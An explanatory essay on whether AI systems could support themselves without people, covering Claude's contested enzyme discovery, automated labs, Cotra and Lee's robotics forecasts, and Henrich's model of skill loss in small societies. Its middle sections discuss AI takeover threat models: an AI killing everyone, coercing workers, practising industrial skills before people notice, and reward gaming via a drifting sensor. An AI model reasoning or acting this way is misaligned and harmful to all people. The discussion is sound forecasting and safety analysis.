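Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered an unusual genetic system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A long series of repeated DNA segments lies next to the enzyme's gene, arranged much like those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

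Anthropic's scientists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 of the enzymes. They picked about 3,500 candidates and narrowed these to 20, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. One agent then noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues stress in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Conventional search programs find only the features that people have specified, and human experts have had to spot the rest.

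The discovery may not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says that his group had studied the same system for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while using it at work. He wondered whether Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used his work. A 2021 journal article had also already described part of the system, one such enzyme and the non-coding stretch of DNA beside it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*.

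Mestre says his unpublished results match Anthropic's. If they do, the pattern is more likely to be real, but Claude was not the first to find it. An independent rediscovery would still be evidence of ability. But if his messages had somehow reached the training data, the agents might have been recalling a discovery people had already made. A test on newly collected DNA that no biologist had examined would avoid this doubt.

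Outside scientists have called the finding interesting but preliminary. Anthropic has not determined what the system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The company's first experiments indicate that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs, but people performed them.

The agents searched a record that people had made by collecting DNA from oceans, soil and other habitats and sequencing it, so they did not learn from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense. The record is large enough for AI systems to search for a long time, and Yoon and colleagues estimate that such databases double in size every four years. That growth would stop if people stopped collecting and sequencing DNA, unless machines took over the work.

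### Laboratories run by AI and robots

Automated laboratories are meant to let AI systems make such measurements themselves. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, describes the aim as a loop in which a general model plans the research and uses specialised tools to design thousands of molecules, an automated laboratory makes and measures them, and the AI system learns from the results. Parts of this loop already work. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier projects in which agents planned and carried out chemical syntheses, but Adaptyv Bio calls the full loop the next phase of AI in biology.

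In a recent test of the design stage, Anthropic had two Claude models design proteins that would attach to 15 chosen targets, and Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience helped test the designs in the laboratory. About a quarter of the designs worked, with hit rates of 26.7% for one model and 22.6% for the other. The rate rose to 35.1% when each target had its own session, compared with a usual 10 to 15%, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. Adaptyv Bio had run design contests for some of the targets, and Claude could see the human entries in four of six contests, although it had instructions not to use them.

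These results are better evidence than a simulator's score because they show whether real proteins attached to their targets. People chose the targets, though, and outside companies provided the laboratories. Even a fully robotic laboratory uses up purified chemicals and plastic parts made in factories elsewhere, so people would still run most of its supply chain.

### Past help and continuing help

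People contributed to every one of these cases by choosing problems, writing the checkers and training the starting models. Critics can fairly conclude that no system has yet learned a science from experience alone. For AI without people, the more important question is whether the help has to continue. A checker that people have already written would still work after they were gone, but samples that somebody must prepare for each experiment would stop arriving.

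People don't need to repeat the help they gave in making the starting model, because a computer can copy its weights. AlphaProof needed 100,000 human proofs at the beginning, but these would have remained available even if mathematicians had stopped writing new ones. AlphaZero needed no human examples, though it learned only board games.

Lean also relies mostly on help that people have already given, since the same checker works for each new theorem. But each problem still has to be translated into Lean correctly. If the translation is slightly wrong, the system may prove a different theorem from the one intended, and the checker will accept it. In experimental science, new questions need new checks. A new type of pump, for example, needs its own tests, and somebody or something has to decide what to measure.

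People have so far kept choosing the problems that machines work on, but machines may be taking over some of this work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI expanded its set of problems after the model had mastered the existing tests. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspected that the model itself had posed some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, and OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. Other language models already set some of their own training problems.

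Deciding which results are worth having is harder. Buzzard found only seven of his 30 manuscripts relevant, and no proof checker could have made that selection. An AI population without people would need results that kept its factories and power plants working, whether or not they would interest number theorists. Measurements could show whether a new alloy lasted longer or a new method used less energy, but they would be a poor guide to research with no immediate use. Number theory, for example, had few practical applications for centuries before it became a basis of modern cryptography.

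Physical work is the largest form of continuing human help, and more intelligence would not remove all of the delay in that work. Silver and Sutton point out that even a new drug designed by AI still needs trials that nobody can finish overnight.

Measurements also need supervision. If a temperature sensor drifts, an agent could earn a high reward while the pump it is meant to cool overheats. Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern could help correct a badly chosen reward before it does much damage. Without people, a second sensor would have to expose the error, or it would go unnoticed until the pump failed.

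## The dispute over when AI could support itself physically

Forecasts differ by decades on when machines could do all on-site physical work, such as replacing a failed sensor, without people. In a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee both gave forecasts for an AI population that could keep growing after every human had died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she added that it might come within five. She illustrated the ten-year forecast by saying that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably live and grow for centuries afterwards.

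Lee gives AI less than a 10% chance of being able to support itself physically within 20 years. He thinks it is as likely as not to happen within 50 years, and sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never will. He found the question hard to quantify, and based his forecast mainly on what he has learned from writing about robots and driverless cars.

### From automated research to automated industry

Cotra expects AI systems to take over AI research before they take over physical work. In her later post on Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that within a couple of years they would reach adequacy in research, meaning they could make some progress with no humans. They might reach parity a couple of years after that, when losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people. The field would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, and she thinks people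 would become a hindrance within another year.

She expects this burst of research to produce systems that learn new skills from far less data than today's systems need. Those skills would include operating robots, mining, electrical engineering and making semiconductors. The main remaining tasks would be putting AI to work in enough places and building enough robots for it to control.

Much of her forecast depends on that fast learning. If a system could learn a miner's job from a few demonstrations, nobody would have to collect huge numbers of examples for every occupation in the supply chain. But this assumes that automated research would find such a method, and that physical practice would not take much longer than practice on a computer.

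Cotra thinks companies would then automate quickly because it would be profitable. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry is less regulated than those that sell directly to consumers, and AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier moved too slowly, AI companies could take over its work themselves.

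Lee was less sure that replacing the workers in a chip factory would be profitable. It would save thousands of salaries, but he suspected machines already did most of the routine work and people were there mainly to fix them. Cotra replied that the real gain would come from building more factories, because AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can readily supply. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but wondered whether the shortage was of workers or of expertise that is hard to write down. Cotra expects AI systems either to train on that expertise or to work it out by trial and error.

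Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, asked about the thousands of less profitable components further up the supply chain. Cotra pointed to general-purpose robots. She compared physical work with mental work. Programmers first wrote specialised software for arithmetic and chess, and broad training later produced systems that became able to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. Driverless cars are an intermediate case because they can handle a wide range of situations but can only drive.

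The comparison leaves out the fact that a company can copy a trained model almost for free but has to pay to build every robot.

Redwood Research's 2026 post on AI timelines, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. Its author's medians are early 2031 and late 2034, but the 2034 date is for a harder milestone that also includes winning wars. Parity in production does not guarantee self-sufficiency, because machines could contribute more than people overall and still need people for something essential.

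The two and a half years between Cotra's dates may also overstate how long she expects the second step to take. Redwood Research explains in a post that each milestone has some chance of arriving very late, and these possible delays add up, which pushes the later median further out. In that post, the median dates for two research milestones are about 3.5 years apart, but the expected wait between them is only about 1.75 years.

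### Why working robots spread slowly

Six years before the conversation, Lee visited George Mason University to see delivery robots made by Starship. They were boxes on wheels that carried lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee could not say exactly why, since the hardware needed no major breakthrough, but he suspected a combination of reliability problems, the cost of human maintenance and thin profit margins.

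Lee drew a similar lesson from driverless taxis. About ten years ago, he said, software from the driverless car company Waymo handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to predict when it would reach 99.99%, which would cut failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The date proved very hard to predict. Waymo's cars now work, but Lee expects the company to need years more to build factories and win regulatory approval before most taxis are driverless.

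Both examples involve machines that move among the public, and lunch deliveries earn little money. A chip factory is a controlled private building that makes a very valuable product, so automation could spread faster there. But a self-sufficient AI population would also need mines, roads and power lines, where conditions are less predictable.

Cotra pointed out that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though they are not yet very useful. She thinks the robots need better "brains" more than better bodies, as driverless cars did. Lee had said on Twitter that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, so he and Cotra disagree more about robot bodies than about AI's mental abilities.

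His first doubt is whether robots can match the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Collier recalled the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers do not yet have sensors that could even record the signals behind human dexterity. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this, much as radar and laser ranging help a driverless car whose cameras are worse than human eyes.

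Lee's other doubt is about running costs. He imagined a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, the robot will not pay for itself, however good its software is.

Lee expects it would take 10 to 20 years to get 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots into use, even with a prototype that matched a person. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate once production of good robots was clearly doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs tend to fall predictably as output grows, but did not think repairability would improve in the same way.

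As a rough calculation, suppose factories make 10,000 suitable robots in the first year and double their output every year, and that no robots wear out. The total would reach about 10 million after ten years, pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and pass a billion in the seventeenth. Cotra's ten-year forecast could therefore fit this growth rate if about 10 million robots were enough, and she did speak of needing "millions of bodies". If Lee is right that it would take 100 million or more, production would have to grow faster to meet her forecast.

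### The last 1% of each job

Lee does not expect humanoid robots to take over most jobs soon, because simpler machines are cheaper. A robot arm fixed to a factory floor may do 90% of a task, as long as someone sets a box of parts beside it. Paying that person costs less than buying a robot that can walk over with the box. He therefore expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then scale up that arrangement.

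The remaining work would be spread around the world. Lee mentioned mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there to do what the machines cannot.

This argument depends on people being available for hire. But as long as they are, firms have little reason to build robots for the last 1%, which could delay self-sufficiency even after engineers know how to automate that work.

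### Self-replicating technology as a second path

Cotra thinks AI systems might not have to wait for robots. In the conversation with Lee, she suggested that superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. In her January post, she had imagined AI systems eventually running inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that could copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

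Such machines would grow much faster than a robot factory. If one of them doubled every six hours, it would have about a trillion descendants in ten days, as long as materials and energy lasted. Bacteria can copy themselves this quickly, but it does not follow that anyone could soon design a self-copying machine of that size that runs an AI system or mines copper.

Lee also compared machines with living things but drew a more cautious conclusion. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, yet they are nowhere near building one that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. A cut finger heals, and he knew of no way to make steel and plastic do the same. He thought sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution, but that the solution might require a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

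This possibility explains part of the gap between the two forecasts. Cotra finds it hard to justify giving it a very low probability, and she and Lee disagree about how fast systems much more intelligent than any human could invent radically new technology. Evidence about today's robots does little to settle their disagreement.

### Whether an AI that killed everyone would doom itself

The need for human labour also affects whether an AI system would try to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replied that both sides could lose, because an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably doom itself too.

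The power grid needs people to run it and replace its parts. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Each stage depends on a few firms in different parts of the world, and much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

AI Impacts considers several objections. A very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce this risk but not remove it, since people still have to learn each trade. The AI could practise first, but people would notice it making semiconductors or running its own power grid more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It could also force or persuade skilled workers to help until it no longer needed them, but it would need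 the cooperation of people all over the world.

The remaining objection is that an AI might not care whether it survived. The reply is that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to kill everyone to seize resources. The post concedes that people sometimes commit murder-suicide and that the risk of an AI doing the same deserves attention.

Readers challenged the argument when it appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). One thought that a system able to kill everyone at once would foresee the problem and secure its independence first. Another suggested that it might keep some people alive, or have enough automated industry to spend years learning to repair and expand the rest.

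The point about time is stronger for some parts of the supply chain than for others. An AI with several years of working processors could put off making new ones, and stocks of fuel and spare parts would last longer once people stopped using them. But power plants need attention within hours or days, so the AI would have to be able to run them from the start.

Yudkowsky himself seems to accept that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, a view The Spectator attributes to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Cotra thinks AI systems might even take control of the world while they still rely on people for important physical work.

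Dependence on people deters an AI only if the AI understands that it depends on them. One LessWrong reader imagined a much less capable AI that seized a large share of the world's computers, communications and power without thinking through the consequences. When it later needed maintenance and tried to call the right people, nobody would be there to answer. AI Impacts makes a reasonable case that a competent AI with long-term goals would wait, but that case doesn't apply to an incompetent one.

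### How many people an industrial society needs

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated in 2010 that maintaining the current level of technological civilisation takes between 100 million and one billion people. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes the upper figure, which is roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial zones of China.

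To support the lower figure, Stross (2010), in *Insufficient Data*, pointed to the number of specialities needed. Civil aviation alone might need half a million people. A speciality with only 500 experts would have to train about 20 new ones a year, and would also need teachers and extra trainees to cover dropouts. The crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could maintain it with the tools and skills on board, but an airliner's crew could not. Stross was writing about space colonies, which would also have to manage without supplies from the rest of humanity. He noted that designing and building one space suit takes hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

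Others have made similar guesses. The economist Tyler Cowen, replying on Marginal Revolution, thought that in a world of only one billion people, mostly from rich countries, those people would be about 15% poorer than they were then. John Q (2025), in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, estimated that about 600 million would be enough. He started with 400 million people in the United States, more than actually live there, then added 100 million abroad to make American imports and another 100 million to supply those workers. A reader called Brett replied that with the right automation, half a million to a million people might be enough.

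Unlike these societies, an AI population would not have to grow food or run hospitals for itself, and it could copy a trained model instead of teaching 20 new specialists a year. It would still need the materials, parts and machines that the specialists make. Brett's figure is 100 to 200 times smaller than Stross's minimum, which shows how much these estimates depend on assumptions about automation.

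Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. This is below Stross's range, as one would expect for a single group of industries, but it is unclear which industries belong in that group. Collier found it hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Including the farmers who feed the miners and the factory workers who make the miners' tools would bring the count closer to the number needed for a whole society. There is no good way to check Cotra's guess until somebody maps the supply chain.

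### AI sustained by people it directs

Self-sufficiency means that AI would need no people, but Cotra also proposed a weaker milestone. A small group of people wearing head cameras would do physical tasks as an AI instructed them through earpieces. They would need no special training, because the AI would have the knowledge. She first suggested a thousand people, then explained that she meant thousands working alongside millions of robots.

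Lee agreed that AI could run a society in this way at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people would not tolerate it. He thought it would take tens of millions of people, but he was unsure and said the number might be in the millions or hundreds of millions. When Cotra asked whether only thousands would be enough, he said no, because the tasks that machines cannot finish are scattered across the economy and the world.

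To illustrate his point with made-up numbers, suppose that AI depends on 50,000 sites, such as mines, power stations and factories, and that each needs one person present at all times. If four people share each post, the sites need 200,000 workers. Cotra's figure would be possible only if most sites could run unattended, or if a few people could travel between them quickly enough. The workers would also need food, housing and medical care, which would require more robots or people.

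| Estimate | What it covers | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Stross | Maintaining technological civilisation | 100 million to 1 billion |
| John Q | Maintaining a modern economy | About 600 million |
| Brett, replying to John Q | The same, with much more automation | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Cotra | Sustaining today's AI systems | Tens of millions |
| Lee | Sustaining a society in which AI directs the workers | Tens of millions |
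| Cotra | Sustaining AI with the help of millions of robots | Thousands |

Cotra thinks the number of people AI systems would need matters because it affects how they could take over. If they needed only hundreds or thousands, a few willing or coerced helpers might be enough. If they needed tens of millions, they would have to control a workforce the size of a country's. She also expects a period in which robots do much of the work and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without the remaining human workers.

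### What would change their minds

Collier asked what the two would look for over the next two or three years. Cotra wanted to know whether engineers could build an excellent robotic hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle to good hands would be cost, which mass production might reduce; otherwise, it would be a lack of knowledge. She would also track how fast hands improve and how many humanoid robots manufacturers make.

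On the mental side, she mentioned a recent advance by Google DeepMind in which robots handled small changes in their surroundings. She expects this technology to improve noticeably within a couple of years, and if it does not improve at all, she would move her forecast for the robot path later. She also expects machines to take over more of the work at TSMC and in power production. If they do not, she would conclude that progress was slower than she thought.

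Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, and above all how much they cost and how easily people can repair them. A rapid rise in their number would suggest that he was wrong, even if the robots had poor hands, because people could redesign other machines to suit them, such as by fitting bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but few of the new robots were humanoid, he would see that as a sign that people still had an essential role.

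The same event could therefore affect their forecasts differently. Suppose a chip factory installed specialised machines and cut its staff from 1,000 to 20. Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee already expects such changes, and he would want to know whether anything could replace the last 20 workers.

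## How human societies build up skills and lose them

The last 20 workers in a chip factory would be hard to replace partly because they learned their skills from other people, who had learned them from others. Most human technology has a similar history. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, describe the accumulation of innovations over many generations as a peculiar ability of our species. Researchers call this cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps and improves the knowledge the last one left.

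Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes how people in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows. The process had 14 steps and used seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Four of the tools were used only for making arrows. Small mistakes in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers could ruin the result. Someone starting from nothing would have to discover the whole process alone, with little reward for getting halfway. A society can develop it in stages, because a person who already has a plain wooden arrow needs to find only one change that makes it fly better.

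Faithful copying preserves each improvement until somebody finds the next. If learners get each of the 14 steps right 95% of the time, about half will learn the whole process correctly, compared with 87% if they get each step right 99% of the time. Improvements also spread through selection. People pay particular attention to skilled and successful members of their group, so better ways of making arrows replace worse ones.

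Recombination joins things people already have, as when someone ties a sharp stone to a branch to make an axe. Every new item adds to the possible combinations. Six items give 41 sets of one, two or three, and 20 items give 1,350. Most of those sets are useless, so a society with more tools has more to discover but can also waste more time on combinations that don't work.

*The origins of human cumulative culture* lists other conditions that researchers have proposed, including teaching, specialisation and large, well-connected populations. The argument about population size comes in large part from a mathematical model that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published in 2004.

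### Henrich's model

Suppose that N people practise a skill such as making nets, and that a number measures how good each of them is. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Choosing the best teacher raises the average, while imperfect copying lowers it:

change in average skill = (best − old average) + average copying error

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its average is 0.577β above its most common value, where β is the spread. Learners' results follow the same kind of curve. Their most common result is worse than the teacher's by an amount α, but a few learners do much better, and some surpass the teacher.

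The rest takes four steps:

1. If the most common skill level in the older generation is m, the average is m + 0.577β.
2. The best of N people will have a skill of about m + β(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm.
3. Subtracting the average from the best leaves a gap of β ln N, which is what learners gain by choosing the best teacher.
4. Copying costs them α − 0.577β on average. This is the transmission loss.

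Subtracting the loss from the gain gives Henrich's result:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Copying loses some skill, so a learner with only one possible teacher will usually get an average one and end up below average. With two to choose from, the better one is likely to be above average, and with enough choice this advantage outweighs the loss. The group gets worse if everyone makes the same mistake, so it also helps when learners make different ones, some of which will happen to be improvements that the next generation can copy.

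Average skill holds steady when the change is zero, which happens at a critical number of learners:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. The critical number of people is exp(6.423), or about 616, when the ratio is 7, and about 4,550 when it is 9. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the critical number by about 2.7, so a moderately harder skill can require a far larger population.

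The table shows what happens to two skills when the number of learners falls from 5,000 to 800. β is 1, and the units of skill are arbitrary.

| Skill | α/β | Learners needed | Change per generation with 5,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 7 | 616 | +2.09 | +0.26 |
| Harder | 9 | 4,550 | +0.09 | −1.74 |

The smaller group still improves at the easier skill, though more slowly, but it gets worse at the harder one. Henrich expects the decline to stop when people settle on simpler methods that a group of their size can maintain. A gifted person might reinvent the harder method, but with so few learners the group would probably lose it again.

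N is the number of people who learn from one another. It can be much larger than a village's population if neighbouring groups meet often, or smaller than the census count if only some people practise the skill. Henrich hoped archaeologists would run experiments to measure α and β for real tools. Without those measurements, the model can explain how a population might lose a skill but cannot predict which skills it will lose.

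### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago rising seas cut them off. Europeans who arrived in the eighteenth century found people with about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

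The clearest evidence that Tasmanians lost skills comes from bone tools, which they were making at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every one from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians kept making stone tools and gradually improved them, as the model would predict if stone tools were easier to copy than bone tools.

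Other losses are less certain. Fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, and early European visitors wrote that the idea of eating fish disgusted Tasmanians. But the archaeologist Bassett has argued that the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, so Tasmanians may never have fished. The loss of warm clothing is inferred from wear marks, which suggest that people used some of the bone tools to make clothes. Henrich lists boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers as things Tasmanians either lost or never developed.

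The cause is also an inference. Henrich took an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact, left out children and most older people, and allowed for a division of work between men and women. That left about 800 people learning any one skill. He argues that isolation had reduced the number of learners below the number needed to maintain the harder skills. He assumes in his model that all human groups have the same mental abilities, and he rejects an earlier archaeologist's description of Tasmania's history as a "slow strangulation of the mind".

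Others have suggested that the Tasmanians' simple tools were a sensible response to a cold, wet coast. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego hunted seals in an even colder place and had bows, seal nets, barbed spears and sewn capes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. He also mentions the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging societies, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest tools for getting food. These comparisons make climate a poor explanation, but there are too few cases to separate the effect of population size from that of other differences between the societies.

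### How the Polar Inuit lost and regained the kayak

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of northwest Greenland had a similar loss more recently, and outsiders recorded its end. Their ancestors arrived around 1250 with kayaks, large skin boats and dog sledges. The community had little or no contact with anyone else from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth. When the explorer John Ross met them in 1818, they thought they were alone in the universe. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) reports that they no longer had kayaks, bows or fishing spears. Later visitors counted 140 people in the 1850s and about 100 in the early 1860s.

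The kayak came back with a small group of migrants from Baffin Island in Canada. Their leader, Qillarsuaq, had fled north after killing two people, according to *Living in an oasis*. About 16 of them reached the Inughuit in the 1860s. One of them told the explorer Knud Rasmussen in 1903 that the migrants had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks and hunt from them, shoot reindeer with bows and spear salmon. The migrants adopted the Inughuit sledge, which was better than their own.

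Explorers' reports establish that the Inughuit had no kayaks, and Rasmussen's interview is first-hand testimony, though about events some 40 years earlier. Nobody recorded why the kayaks had disappeared. Hastrup, Andersen and colleagues (2018), in *Life around the North Water ecosystem*, connect the loss with isolation, a shrinking population and the need for wood to build kayaks. Nunatsiaq News' *Taissumani, July 10* calls the reasons unknown. The date of the loss is also uncertain. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2017) reports a surprisingly recent radiocarbon date for a kayak found in the region in 1921.

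The Inughuit were few enough for Henrich's model to apply. If one person in five was learning a given skill, as he estimated for Tasmania, 140 people would include only 28 learners, too few to maintain any skill with an α/β above about 3.9. But in such a small community, a skill could also vanish by accident if the few people who had it died before teaching anyone. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) lists both this kind of random loss and incomplete copying as reasons why small populations lose complex technology.

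Later events do not settle the cause either. The Inughuit still numbered only about 250 around 1910, yet they kept their kayaks. Their new contacts may have given them more people to learn from. They also had more wood by then, and a trading station that opened in 1910 supplied it steadily. The migrants may therefore have succeeded because they brought the missing knowledge when the Inughuit could get the wood they had lacked.

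People in the Banks Islands in the Pacific also lost the skill of making canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century, people on the largest island were gradually relearning it, but their canoes were cruder than the old ones and could not travel beyond the local islands. Henrich acknowledges that the evidence from these islands is too thin to favour any particular explanation.

### The dispute over population size

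Critics doubt both Henrich's model and the history it is meant to explain. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, accept only one Tasmanian loss as certain, that of bone points. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. After Tasmanians stopped making them, they still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters, mined ochre and learned a large repertoire of songs and dances. If those skills were harder than making bone points, Tasmanians kept the harder skills and lost an easier one, the opposite of what the model predicts.

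Vaesen and colleagues call Tasmanian bark canoes seaworthy and harder to make than bone points, while Henrich calls the same boats crude canoe-rafts and says women often had to swim beside them in cold water, pulling them along.

Another objection is that children in small societies learn many skills from their parents, who are seldom the best practitioners around. In simulations that Vaesen and colleagues cite, population size made no difference when learners copied only their parents, or when they copied whatever most people did. When learners copied people at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Dwight Read had raised a similar objection about ten years earlier.

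Henrich had already considered parents in the 2004 paper. If learners copy the best person a share p of the time and their parents otherwise, his formula becomes:

change in average skill = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical number of learners stays the same. However, this version of the formula assumes that children copy their parents without loss, since average skill doesn't change when p is zero. If children also learn imperfectly from their parents, skills will do worse than the formula predicts.

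In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues argue that people typically learn from their parents first and then from someone else who is clearly better. Aka foragers in Central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters and respected shamans. This is good evidence that p is above zero. Apart from the problem with parental copying, Henrich's result needs nothing more. Henrich and colleagues leave the Tasmanian case for a separate paper and say that little in the theory depends on it.

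Vaesen and colleagues also point out that a population can respond to the loss of its experts. Learners can practise longer. If disease kills part of a fishing community and the survivors catch 90 fish a day with their nets instead of 100, they may still keep using the nets rather than change to something simpler, because they have fewer people to feed.

Comparisons between societies offer a broader test than any single case. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation for the complexity of people's tools. Only two supported population size. In four of the others, complexity was related only to environmental risk, roughly how likely people are to go hungry when hunting or gathering fails. The idea is that people facing greater risk make more efficient tools, which tend to have more parts. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*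 (2020) claims that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools fit this explanation, and that Henrich's mechanism would require implausibly high levels of skill. Vaesen and colleagues are more cautious, because some studies have found no effect of risk either.

In one of the two supportive studies, *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored one, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16, as the writer Matt Ridley explained in a newspaper column. Places with larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. The other study covered 45 small-scale farming and herding societies.

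Kline and Boyd argued that earlier studies had failed to find this pattern because they used continental populations without data on how much neighbouring groups met. A band of 50 people on a continent may learn from thousands of others, while isolation is easier to identify on islands. Henrich and colleagues also object that the studies that failed to find the pattern counted the people in each group rather than the people who shared knowledge. This distinction follows directly from the model. But unless researchers measure contact independently, they can explain away any small group with complex tools by supposing that it had many contacts.

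*Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that neither the Tasmanian nor the Oceanian data support Henrich's model. Counting a tool's parts is also an imperfect measure, since a tool with few parts can be hard to make well. This weakens studies on both sides, because those that found no link with population size relied on similar counts.

Across societies, then, population size doesn't reliably predict how complex people's tools are. This doesn't settle whether the mechanism in Henrich's model works at all, which is easier to test where researchers can control group size.

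### Group size in the laboratory

Maxime Derex and his colleagues ran such a test in 2013 with 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched a short video about making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one in a computer game. Each student played 15 rounds, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, and could copy or improve on existing designs. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reported that larger groups improved their designs more often and that good ideas spread quickly as members copied what worked. In Henrich's formula, going from 2 learners to 16 adds about 2.1β to the change in average skill per round.

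A separate team reached a similar result at about the same time. *United We Improve* (Yong, 2013) described the two experiments together as evidence that larger, more sociable groups are better at maintaining complex skills.

But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data from Derex's experiment and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Henrich and colleagues still count the experiment among several laboratory tests that support the theory. Even if Derex's reading is right, the students drew simple objects over 15 rounds and could see one another's work. The result would show that group size can affect how skills develop, but not that it explains what people lost in Tasmania over thousands of years.

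### Specialists

Larger societies usually divide up work, which could explain why they have complex tools even if Henrich's mechanism is weak. A full-time blacksmith has more time to practise than a farmer who occasionally mends a hoe. Vaesen and colleagues note that neither of the two supportive studies accounted for specialisation. It also reduces the number of people who learn each skill, which in Henrich's model should make the skill harder to keep.

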